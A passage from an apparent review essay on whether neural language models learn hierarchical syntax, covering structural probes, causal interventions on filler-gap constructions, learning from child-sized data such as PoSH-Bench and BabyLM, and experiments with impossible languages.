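Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives "Dogs" the vector (1, 0, 0, 2), "she" (1, 1, 1, 9), "owns" (1, 1, 0, 4) and "bark" (0, 0, 0, 5). The fourth number might record something unrelated to syntax. A matrix that drops it produces the last column of this table.

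| Pair | Words apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance, full vectors | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, bark | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dogs, owns | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| she, owns | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| owns, bark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dogs, she | 1 | 2 | 51 | 2 |
| she, bark | 2 | 3 | 19 | 3 |

In the full vectors, "bark" is closer to "owns" than to its subject. After the probe applies the linear transformation B, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them in the syntax tree, so joining the pairs at distance 1 rebuilds the tree. The probe uses squared distances because the links in this example are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up along a path.

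Real networks match a sentence's tree only approximately. Using the best layer of the larger BERT model, the probe placed 82.5% of the links correctly on newspaper sentences, though neither BERT nor ELMo was trained on trees. Joining every word to the next one gets 48.9%, and a network with random, untrained weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors got 59.8%. The tree took up only a small part of each word's vector, since a matrix that reduced the vector to 64 to 128 numbers did as well as one that kept all 768 or 1,024, depending on the model.

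### What a probe can get wrong

The probe is trained on tens of thousands of syntax trees, so it might learn the task itself and use the network only to identify the words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 31, and trained probes to predict the labels. Knowledge of English doesn't help with this task, so a probe that succeeds must have memorized the word labels.

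They then compared each probe's score on random labels with its score on a real task, naming each word's part of speech. On ELMo's vectors, a simple linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels right. A probe with one extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second is so good at memorizing that we can learn much less about ELMo from its score.

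Probes can also rely on meaning. A probe could link "dogs" and "bark" because dogs bark, without using any syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on Jabberwocky text, in which nonsense words replace many of the content words but grammatical words and endings stay. With a probe that learns to rebuild the tree directly, scores for BERT, GPT-2 and a third model fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above the baseline built from context-free word vectors. With Hewitt and Manning's probe, GPT-2 scored slightly worse than a rule that joins each word to the next. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the models, because the probes, trained on ordinary text, may themselves have depended on its meaning. They ask for probes trained on nonsense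 sentences too.

Some of the parses are wrong. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), probes do far better than a baseline that uses only word distance, but their accuracy falls as linked words get further apart or lie deeper in the tree. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", the noun right before the verb is enough to cause a wrong parse. These errors too may come from the probe, since most links in its training sentences joined neighbouring words.

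*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports that probes can also pick up distinctions missing from the trees they were trained on. It compares questions about three kinds of embedded clause, roughly as in "What did she see him fix?", "What did she say he fixed?" and "What did she expect him to fix?" In the standard trees, the embedded subject and its verb are equally far apart in all three. In 13 models, the probe placed them closer together than in "him fix" when the clause had a tensed verb ("he fixed") and further apart when it had an infinitive with "to" ("him to fix"). Chomsky's Minimalism predicts this pattern, but word distance doesn't, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both "him fix" and "he fixed". This is the kind of result that Futrell and Mahowald said would count in favour of generative linguistics, although it concerns one contrast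 in English.

None of these checks shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. The vector for "cabinet" could contain enough information to identify "keys" as the subject because earlier words leave traces in later vectors. The model could still be predicting "are" from something else. To test this, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the prediction changes.

### Moving a gap from one sentence to another

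Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with filler-gap dependencies, the links between moved words and their gaps. They used Pythia, a family of open base models, and report mainly on the version with 1.4 billion parameters. The sentence can end after "I know who the man liked", but after "I know that the man liked" an object such as "him" has to follow. The experiment has four steps:

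1. Run the model on the "who" sentence (the source) and save its vector s at one word, such as "the", in one layer.
2. Run it on the "that" sentence (the base), and stop at the same word and layer, where the vector is b.
3. Replace one component of b with the same component of s, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it now expects a full stop instead of "him".

The component is a direction **a** in the space of vectors, and the swap is

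$$b' = b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a$$

If b is (2, 5), s is (7, 1) and **a** is (1, 0), the swap changes only the first number and gives (7, 5). A training procedure finds the direction that makes the swap work best, without changing the model.

Success on the training construction is weak evidence, because the procedure searches for a direction that succeeds there. A better test is whether a direction learned from some constructions works on another. Linguists have long proposed that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share one mechanism for gaps, and Boguraev and colleagues tested seven of these constructions.

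| Construction | With a moved word | Without | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | "." or "him" |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | "." or "him" |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | "?" or "him" |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | "was" or "him" |
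| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | "." or "the boy" |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | "was" or "it" |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | "." or "the boy" |

They measured the effect with a score called ODDS, which adds up how strongly the model favoured the base sentence's continuation before the swap and how strongly it favours the source's continuation afterwards:

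$$\text{ODDS}=\log\frac{P(\text{base}\mid\text{before})}{P(\text{source}\mid\text{before})}+\log\frac{P(\text{source}\mid\text{after})}{P(\text{base}\mid\text{after})}$$

Suppose "him" has a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.02 before the swap, and afterwards "him" has 0.05 and the full stop 0.25. The score is ln 10 + ln 5, or about 3.9. If the swap changes neither probability, the score is zero.

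One control was subject-verb agreement, which also connects distant words but involves no gap. In the other, the model had to predict a full stop after a verb like "ran" and an object after one like "liked". A direction that merely made full stops more likely everywhere would have affected the second control.

When the researchers learned a direction from six constructions and applied it to the seventh, the effect was significantly larger than in either control at every word position they tested in single-clause sentences. So the model uses a shared component across constructions that look quite different, and changing that component changes its predictions.

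The sharing was uneven, though. Transfer was weaker when one sentence was about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), even within one construction, although the usual grammatical account of gaps doesn't depend on this difference. Rarer constructions tended to gain the most from directions learned from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model develops separate mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones that are similar. Topicalization, a rare construction that bears little resemblance to the others, gained little. Relative clauses were the most common of the seven constructions, but directions learned from them did not transfer widely.

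Directions learned from single clauses also transferred poorly to sentences whose gap is one clause deeper, as in "I know who the nurse said the man liked". The effect dropped at "said" and recovered only towards "liked". This limit matters more for hierarchy than the others, because a grammar treats the gap the same way however many clauses intervene. Boguraev and colleagues note that human behaviour also has exceptions and errors, so imperfect transfer need not mean the model lacks a rule. All their sentences were in English and built from templates.

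### How general the shared mechanism is

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model with GPT-2's architecture, trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalization, which hardly ever occurs in speech to children. Following earlier work, they treated a score above 8 as a strong effect and a score of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate.

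| Direction learned from | Tested on | Highest ODDS, fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | New questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | New topicalized sentences | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

Here too, the constructions share some representation, but less than we would expect from a single general mechanism. Transfer was again weaker when one sentence involved a person and the other a thing. Topicalization also transferred more to other constructions than questions did, the reverse of what Desai and Nair had predicted from frequency, but this difference disappeared with further training. They conclude that the model's representations are specific to particular items and constructions, and that the model needs far more text than a child does to learn even these. (The next section discusses how much we can infer from that comparison.)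 They didn't test islands, where English forbids a gap, so a direction that represents "an object is missing" might still work there.

Desai and Nair cite work by Howitt and colleagues, who gave recurrent networks extra examples of one filler-gap construction and found no improvement on the others. If the networks used one shared mechanism for these constructions, the extra training should have improved the others too. The networks were of an older design, so this result doesn't strictly conflict with the evidence above.

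### Grammatical features across languages

A direction learned from English could reflect patterns specific to English. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether models encode number, gender, tense and similar properties once for all languages or separately for each. They studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

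They first trained a sparse autoencoder on each model. This second network rewrites a vector as the sum of a few items from a large set of "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognize, such as plural nouns. They then trained a probe for each property in each language and picked the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

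To test whether the shared features mattered, the researchers removed every feature that two or more languages had in common. The accuracy of the probes for Llama fell to 61%, which is close to guessing. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages had nearly the same effect (64%). This shows that the probes rely on the shared features, but the model itself might rely on something else.

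In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues forced a single feature in the model to an unusually high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the translation in the intended way, for example from present to past tense, and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. So the model's output depends on features that several languages share.

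For some properties, one feature wasn't enough. The researchers also had to tune the values for each property and language, and values outside the normal range sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had much less influence on what the model wrote, the problem that makes probes alone unreliable. The finding fits with *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, which found that the mechanisms for agreement in smaller models overlap across languages. Both findings concern categories such as plural and past, which a grammar needs but a learner could have without grouping words into phrases.

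### Could a memorizer look the same?

Some researchers have tried to infer what a model represents from the order in which it learns. A model that forms abstract categories should treat a whole class of words alike before it learns how each word is used, while a model that stores examples should learn the individual uses first and develop the class from them.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, measured how much GPT-2's predictions differed from verb to verb over the course of its training. They compared 35 verbs like "give" with 36 like "walk". After "gave it to the", people usually mention a recipient, and after "walked to the", a place. The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs of the same class. With two other classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", the two changes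 came at the same time. A simple baseline that only counted which words followed each verb showed the opposite order, and Jian and Manning concluded that the model has a bias toward abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. Their simulated learner keeps a separate tally for each verb, and nothing it learns about "give" affects "sell". Its estimate that word t follows a verb is

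$$\hat P(t)=\frac{\text{count}(t)+k}{n+kV}$$

where n is the number of words seen after that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 here), and k sets how cautious the learner is. After a single sighting, the probability of the word it saw jumps to about 9% if k is 0.01, but only to 0.2% if k is 1. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs came first in about 98% of simulations or more. With k at 1, the class difference came first in 70% and the individual differences in 17%.

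This is partly because of how the two tests work. The test for classes requires only that verbs be closer to their own class than to the other, so tiny differences can be enough. The test for individual verbs requires the differences to reach a fixed size. A learner that changes slowly therefore passes the first test well before the second.

Houghton and Kapatsinski argue only that the order of learning can't show whether GPT-2 is a memorizer. They also doubt that memorizing and generalizing are clearly distinct in a network, since part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell". The same caution applies to Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), who trained networks on an artificial language in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* and found that they learned the broadest word categories first and the finest last. The order isn't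 always so clear in real models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of Pythia's word-for-word memorization develops before its score on BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, first levels off.

A better test uses a language in which counting words isn't enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, built one with two patterns of three adjacent words, BAA and ABA, where A and B each stand for a class of 20 words. Words of a class M occur with the first pattern and words of a class N with the second. Both patterns contain two A's and one B, so a learner that only tracked which words occur together couldn't tell M from N. A network trained on this language learned to separate them some time after it had learned to tell A from B. When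 the researchers changed every BAA to ABA, a second network failed to separate M from N even with 15 times as much training.

This rules out word counts as the explanation and shows that a network can treat a pattern as a unit. But the patterns are only three words long and have no phrases inside phrases, so sensitivity to word order would be enough to explain the result. The network was also small and learned by filling in blanks.

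*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses another advantage of artificial languages. Because the researchers know the true grammar, they can calculate how well a learner who knew it perfectly would predict each string. If a network does better than that on strings from its training text, it must have memorized some of them. If its predictions improve equally on training strings and new ones, it is learning the grammar. This calculation isn't possible for English because nobody has written down its full grammar.

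### What "has hierarchical structure" means

Saying that a model has hierarchical structure may mean that its vectors contain most of a sentence's tree, that it uses certain grammatical properties when it predicts, or that it builds a tree and derives its predictions from it. The probes support the first claim, with errors that could come from the probe or the model. The interventions support the second for a handful of properties. None of these results establishes the third. A model could handle all seven constructions in single clauses by keeping track of a missing object until it reaches a verb with a place for it, without grouping any words into phrases.

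Futrell and Mahowald's position falls between the second and third claims. They say that models represent the kinds of structure linguists propose, in a continuous vector space, but they accept that the parses can be wrong and that models may not generalize as people do. The evidence fits this position well, though it would also fit a collection of narrower, overlapping mechanisms.

A more decisive experiment would change the tree while keeping the words the same. In "the keys to the cabinet that", the next clause can describe either the keys or the cabinet. Researchers could learn a direction that switches between the two and check whether it changes everything that depends on the choice, such as whether "was" or "were" follows and what a later "it" or "they" refers to. If one direction did all this in nonsense sentences, across several clauses and in several languages, that would be strong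 evidence that the model uses a tree. If each consequence needed its own direction, or the effect disappeared with unfamiliar words, the narrower description would fit better.

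## Whether grammar can be learned from as much text as a child hears

Most of the models in these experiments were trained on far more words than any child hears. Yang and colleagues collect estimates of how many words children have heard by age five, which range from 6 million to 60 million. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about a learner with that much language, so networks trained on a similar amount test it best.

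### How word statistics can reveal phrases

Text doesn't mark where phrases begin and end, so a learner has to work that out from the words. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, explain one way to do it. Their learner gets sentences from an artificial language, each labelled with its kind, and has to label new ones. Here is a toy language, much smaller than theirs, in which every sentence has four letters:

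- A phrase of type X is "ab" or "cd".
- A phrase of type Y is "ad" or "cb".
- A sentence of kind 1 is X followed by X or Y.
- A sentence of kind 2 is Y followed by X or Y.

This gives 16 sentences, eight of each kind. For example, "abcb" is kind 1 and "cbab" is kind 2. The learner sees only the letters and the kind. Single letters are no help, because each of the four occurs equally often in both kinds. Pairs of neighbouring letters are more useful:

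| Pair | Occurrences in kind 1 | Occurrences in kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 6 | 2 |
| cd | 6 | 2 |
| ad | 2 | 6 |
| cb | 2 | 6 |
| ba, bc, da, dc | 2 each | 2 each |

"ab" and "cd" behave alike, so the learner can treat them as two forms of one thing. The same is true of "ad" and "cb". The pairs in the last row cross the boundary between two phrases and don't favour either kind. The learner can now rewrite every sentence as a string of X's and Y's and repeat the procedure one level up. It needs this second step because XY and YX contain the same phrases but belong to different kinds.

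Parley and colleagues studied languages with several levels, in which a phrase can have two or three parts. An "ab" might therefore be a whole phrase or the start of "abc". Their algorithm handles this ambiguity by subtracting from each triple's statistics the part that its pairs already explain. They prove that it recovers all the rules when the language has enough symbols. The number of sentences it needs grows with the square of the number of symbols when few rules overlap, but with the fifth power in a three-level language that uses a quarter of all possible combinations. In that language, doubling the symbols means 32 times as many sentences.

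For convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, the number of examples needed grew at the rate the algorithm predicts. This suggests that the networks learn in a similar way to the algorithm, though Parley and colleagues only conjecture this. They also tried a network with the built-in assumption that phrases have two or three parts. The number of examples it needed grew at the same rate, but on three-level languages it needed far fewer than the transformer. In this case the built-in bias wasn't necessary for learning the phrases, but it greatly reduced the amount of data required, which is what the argument about children concerns.

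The method works only if phrases leave traces in neighbouring words. If kind 1 were XX or YY and kind 2 were XY or YX, every pair would occur equally often in both kinds, and the learner would have nothing to start from. The learner also needs labels, whereas a language model only predicts the next word. Parley and colleagues expect a similar mechanism in language models but haven't shown it. Unlike English, their languages can't put a phrase inside another of the same type, as in "the keys to the cabinet in the kitchen".

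### Two rules that fit the same questions

So a network can find phrases in principle, but it may not prefer rules that use them. Yes/no questions are the usual test of whether it does. English forms them by moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front, but nearly all the questions children hear would also fit a rule that moves the first auxiliary.

McCoy and colleagues built a set of training examples that fits both rules. One example, given in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), turns "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" In the test sentences, a clause inside the subject has its own auxiliary, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks tended to move the first auxiliary, here "doesn't", to the front. Only networks that received the syntax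 tree along with the words got the rule right. Two other groups later found that transformers failed too.

Ahuja and colleagues suspected the training objective, meaning what the network has to predict. The earlier studies had scored a network only on the question it produced. A language model has to predict the statement as well. For the walrus example, which has 21 tokens including a marker that asks for a question, the two losses, added up token by token, are

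$$\text{loss}_{12}+\dots+\text{loss}_{21}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{loss}_{1}+\dots+\text{loss}_{21}$$

In a comparison of five objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passives, only the language-modelling loss consistently led to the structural rule. Another objective used the same type of network and left out only the loss terms for the statement, so the difference comes from what the network has to predict.

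A likely reason is that in half of the training examples the network only has to copy a statement, and some of those statements have a clause inside the subject. A network scored only on its output can copy "does" from the input without using the sentence's structure. A language model that has read "My walrus that the dogs do like" has to predict "does" before seeing it, and the verb must agree with "walrus", not "dogs". It can therefore learn sentence structure from statements and use it in questions.

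Ahuja and colleagues also asked why networks prefer the structural rule when the other one fits the data too. They scored grammars G for a set of sentences D by Bayes's rule:

$$P(G\mid D)\propto P(G)\,P(D\mid G)$$

Simpler grammars get a higher prior probability, P(G). Taking the negative logarithm of P(G) times the probability of the data given G yields the length of the grammar plus the length of the data given the grammar. Katzir says that a learner should minimize this sum and that next-word training doesn't. Transformers learned the structural rule on the artificial data where a phrase-based grammar had the better score, but not in one case where a grammar based on word order scored better. What these small networks learned therefore matched the better-scoring grammar, even though their training had no explicit term for simplicity. This is a correlation over a handful of datasets, but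 it weakens Katzir's objection to the training formula.

The preference isn't automatic, though. Ahuja and colleagues switched off parts of the trained networks and found one subnetwork that followed the structural rule and another that followed word order. The two coexisted throughout training, but adding examples that fit only the structural rule ended this coexistence. Murty and colleagues had earlier found that transformers sometimes switch to the structural rule only long after they stop making mistakes on the training examples.

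### The same test on speech to children

The researchers chose how many copied statements with complicated subjects to include in these datasets, but speech to children has few. For *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of transcribed English speech to children. Sentences in this speech average 5 words, compared with 25 in Wikipedia.

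The networks learned the general patterns well. Their perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next word, was about 20 on new text, roughly equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words, compared with 24 for a model that counted sequences of up to five words. On most of 24 tests of other grammatical rules, most runs scored above 90%.

Yedetore and colleagues started from sentences such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six candidate questions from each by copying one of the two auxiliaries to the front and deleting one of the original auxiliaries, the other or neither. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", but the networks most often gave the highest probability to questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" These two differ only in the first word, so a network has to connect that word with the form of the last one to choose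 correctly. Only two of the six candidates fit a rule that ignores word order: the correct one, and the one that copies the main auxiliary to the front without deleting anything. The recurrent networks picked one of these two 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with 33% for random choice.

This experiment used the same next-word objective that worked for Ahuja and colleagues, so the objective alone can't be enough. Tracking the subject across a clause must also help the network predict the next word, and in short sentences it seldom does. Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from the same speech, sometimes after next-word training. These networks too relied on word order and on particular words. The researchers conclude that people either have stronger biases than these networks or learn from something besides the words.

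The order of the training text may help a little. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reports Mueller and Linzen's finding that models learn structural rules more readily if they start with simpler language, such as speech to children, before moving on to harder text.

### Four rules, from 10 to 100 million words

Question formation involves only one of the rules in the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and Yedetore's networks were trained on fewer words than many five-year-olds have heard. PoSH-Bench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in February 2026, covers four rules. They trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets is transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations between adults, because children overhear a lot. The rest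 is children's stories, older books and simple encyclopedia articles.

They then made a filtered version of the three smaller sets. For questions, they removed every question whose subject contains a relative clause. For "-self" words, they removed every sentence with at least two nouns or pronouns before such a word. They checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences for each rule and found no questions that would distinguish between the two possible rules, but six sentences that could teach the rule for "-self" words. Islands and "wanna" needed no filter, since ordinary sentences don't show a child what is forbidden.

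The test has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine sentence types, and guessing would give 50%. Trained on the filtered 10 million words, the networks averaged 65% over the four rules. At 50 million words they reached 69%, and at 100 million, with nothing filtered out, 74%. Restoring the direct evidence at the rate children hear it made little difference. So networks can partly learn all these rules from sentences that don't illustrate them, which counts against the view that such sentences are useless without innate grammar.

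The averages combine very different results, however, and the comparison with children shows this best. (The children's scores are for acting out or producing sentences, so only the trends are comparable. A child who scores 38% isn't doing worse than a network at 50%.)

| Rule | Younger children | Older children | Network, 10 million words | Network, 50 million | Network, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
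| No gap after "before" or "after" clauses begin | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 72.1% | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| No gap in a clause that describes a noun | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) | 51.2% | 48.5% | 63.9% |
| Yes/no questions | 38% (3 to 4½) | 80% (4½ to 6) | 53.7% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| "-self" words | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 55.0% | 66.6% | 73.1% |

The networks matched children on the first rule but made almost no progress on questions. Networks trained on Wikipedia did slightly better on questions, scoring 60% to 62% regardless of how much text they were trained on, perhaps because encyclopedia sentences contain more embedded clauses.

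The rise on "-self" words may show only that the networks learned to match the word to the nearest noun. Most of the rise comes from pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself", where that cue gives the right answer and the networks went from 66% to 92%. Other pairs put a misleading noun closer to the "-self" word, as in "The girl said that the man who saw the woman hurt himself". On the set that includes these, the networks scored 45% at 10 million words and 55% at 100 million.

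The score on "wanna" was the highest, 80% at 10 million words and 93% at 100 million, but it is hard to interpret. The test compares "When do you wanna go?" with the ungrammatical "Who do you wanna go?" Yang and colleagues left out "Who do you want to go?", which is grammatical, because "want to" is so much more common than "wanna" that the comparison would mostly measure frequency. Without that sentence, a network could pass by assigning low probability to any question with "who" and "go" in those places. The networks trained on Wikipedia, where "wanna" must be rare, scored 21% to 41%. Leaving out the "wanna" test removes most of the advantage that child-like text had over Wikipedia.

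If children have a head start, one would like to know what it consists of. Yang and colleagues gave networks three candidate biases and trained them on the filtered 10 million words:

- **Practice with nesting.** The network first learned an artificial language of matching brackets, which has structure inside structure but no words.
- **Attention to trees.** During training, the network learned to attend to words according to their distance in the syntax tree.
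- **A short memory that grows.** The network at first favoured nearby words, and this preference faded. The idea comes from a hypothesis that children's limited memory helps them learn.

On general tests of grammar, the network with trees did best, followed by the one with the short memory. On PoSH-Bench, all three scored about the same as a plain network, and the one with trees came last overall, although it was best on "-self" words. The bracket language helped a little with questions. These results are a problem for both sides of the debate, because plain networks and the network with built-in syntax trees both fell short of children. Yang and colleagues note that they tested one version of each bias at one size, so other versions might do better.

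### The BabyLM challenge

Researchers have tried many more designs through the BabyLM challenge, which since 2023 has invited them to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the first three rounds, along with related studies, in September 2026. The best model in their comparison, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on BLiMP, the standard set of minimal pairs, after 10 million words, and 86% after 100 million. Individual people choose the expected answer about 90% of the time.

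There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that a child need only be a slightly better learner than these models. The top models learn partly by filling in blanks using the words that come afterward, which a listener hasn't heard yet. The best model that only predicts the next word scored 75% after 100 million words. The rules also let a model read its text up to ten times, so a model given 100 million words can read up to a billion in total. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's text was speech to children, since the organizers allowed entrants to add their own data.

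BLiMP also covers mostly ordinary grammar. Small models do much worse on the rarer constructions at issue in the argument about children, such as those in PoSH-Bench. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the challenge doesn't show whether a learner without biases specific to language can acquire syntax from what a child hears. Current models may fail where another learner without a built-in grammar would succeed.

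Models scored about the same whether or not their text contained speech to children, and Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. This conclusion is less secure, since it isn't clear that children depend on such speech either. Bazin and colleagues themselves cite a study of Tsimane children in Bolivia, who hear very little speech directed at them. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track with English, Dutch and Chinese, which will help show how much of this is specific to English.

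Two further studies tested the BabyLM models on things children do early. Vázquez Martínez and Yang used recordings of 12 children aged two to three talking with their mothers. They hid each "the" or "a" that a child said before a noun and had 45 models, most of them from BabyLM, predict it from the conversation so far. They then asked two things about the results:

- **Do the articles combine freely with nouns?** A speaker who has the rule should use both articles with a certain share of nouns, which one can calculate from how often each noun comes up. The calculation predicts 24% for the children, who in fact did so with 25%.
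- **Do the articles fit the conversation?** When a mother asks "Is it the dog or the little boy?", a child who answers with "a dog" sounds odd. Adults talking to each other switch articles on the same noun about 22% of the time, and the children did so 23% of the time.

Thirty models passed the first test, including some trained on 10 million words. But on the second test, two of those small models switched articles about 43% of the time, which suggests that they chose articles with little regard for what the speakers were talking about. Only two models passed both tests, and they were trained on 100 million and 30 billion words, while the children had heard an estimated 10 to 20 million. The second test concerns the use of grammar more than its form, so a model might fail it and still have learned the syntax. But the results do show that a model trained on about as much text as a child hears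 can learn to combine articles with nouns properly without learning to choose them according to what the speakers are talking about.

Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, chose a rule for which children hear especially little evidence. English allows "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" They cite a count of 11,308 utterances to children, which contained 13 questions of the first type and none of the second. A child who rejected the second type because it never occurs would, by the same reasoning, nearly reject grammatical questions like "Who did you say that Sue loves?", which occurred only twice.

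The eight models tested ranged from networks trained on 8.6 million words of speech to children up to Llama 3.2 3B, whose training text would take a child about 800,000 years to hear. All except Llama usually gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability than the grammatical one. The comparison is rough because it compares the probability of a verb with that of a noun after "Who did you say that", and the verbs included "are" and "have", which are much more common than nouns like "scientists". Still, the results show no sign that the small models had learned the rule.

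### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

If children start with a bias toward the grammar of human languages, they should find other kinds of language hard to learn. Chomsky has argued that language models don't. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on versions of English altered in unnatural ways. Some versions scrambled the words of every sentence at random. Others had rules that depended on counting words, such as placing a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. GPT-2 had more trouble with the altered versions than with English.

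Bowers and Mitchell object in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that several of the altered languages were almost as easy to learn as English, and that the hardest was the randomly scrambled one. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reply that every altered version was harder than English. Both claims can be true, since some versions may have been only slightly harder.

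Bowers and Mitchell are right that random scrambling is a poor test, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a change can be undone, like reversing every sentence. Each original sentence s then corresponds to exactly one altered sentence f(s), and a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on both:

$$-\log P(f(s)) = -\log P(s)$$

If a reversibly altered language is harder for a network to learn, the difficulty must come from the network's own bias. Random scrambling can't be reversed, so it makes a language harder for any predictor, however unbiased. Three different words have six possible orders, so scrambling them can add as much as ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, to the loss.

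In 2025, the linguist Tim Hunter raised a different problem, this one with the counting-rule comparison. The natural language put the marker directly after the verb, and the unnatural one put it several words later. Neither position depends on phrases, so the result may show only that models link nearby words more easily. A test for a preference for phrases would compare the counting rule with a rule that puts the marker at the end of a phrase.

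Ziv and colleagues extended the test to Italian, Russian and Hebrew, using changes that can be undone. The examples here are invented.

| Change | "The old dog slept in the sun today" becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a random point | The old (mark) today sun the in slept dog | Harder than the original in English, Italian and Russian |
| Reverse the whole sentence | today sun the in slept dog old The | Easier than the original in Italian |
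| Swap the first and third words | dog old The slept in the sun today | Easier than the original in all four languages |
| Put a marker three words after the verb instead of right after it | The old dog slept in the sun (mark) today | Still easier in Italian and Russian than English with the marker right after the verb |

*Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise finds that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than altered ones, but that Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for it than English with the words rearranged in groups of three. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), each language was close in difficulty to its own altered versions, so Russian and all its variants were harder than every version of most other languages. Comparisons between languages are hard to interpret, because a language with many word forms can have a higher loss for reasons unrelated to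 whether people can learn it. Comparisons within a language are more reliable, and they show a bias against some unnatural changes but not others.

Futrell and Mahowald accept this and don't claim that models share all human biases. They think the useful question is which biases the models' successes and failures reveal. One is a preference for linking words that are close together, which would help with language but also with many other tasks. They also doubt that people are as limited as the argument requires. In the 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an invented, supposedly impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. This weakens the argument against models, although the volunteers already spoke a language. It would be more relevant to know what infants would do with such a language, but no one can ethically raise a child on one.

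A next-word predictor would do most to settle the dispute if it read at most 30 million words of the kind children hear, once through, and then matched six-year-olds on questions and on sentences where a misleading noun comes between a "-self" word and the word it refers to. If it did so in several languages, generative linguists could no longer argue that children hear too little evidence for a learner without rules of grammar. If many different designs kept failing, and a network with one specific constraint built in succeeded on the same text, that would be the positive evidence for innate grammar that PoSH-Bench looked for and didn't find.

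## Whether grammar is learned apart from meaning and world knowledge

Many tests of grammar use sentences that make sense, so a model can pass them by using meaning instead of grammar. In "Dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", the verb agrees with "dogs", but a network could also prefer "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Nonsense sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" remove that possibility. If a model's grammar is separate from meaning, it should still get agreement right in them.

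### Agreement in nonsense sentences

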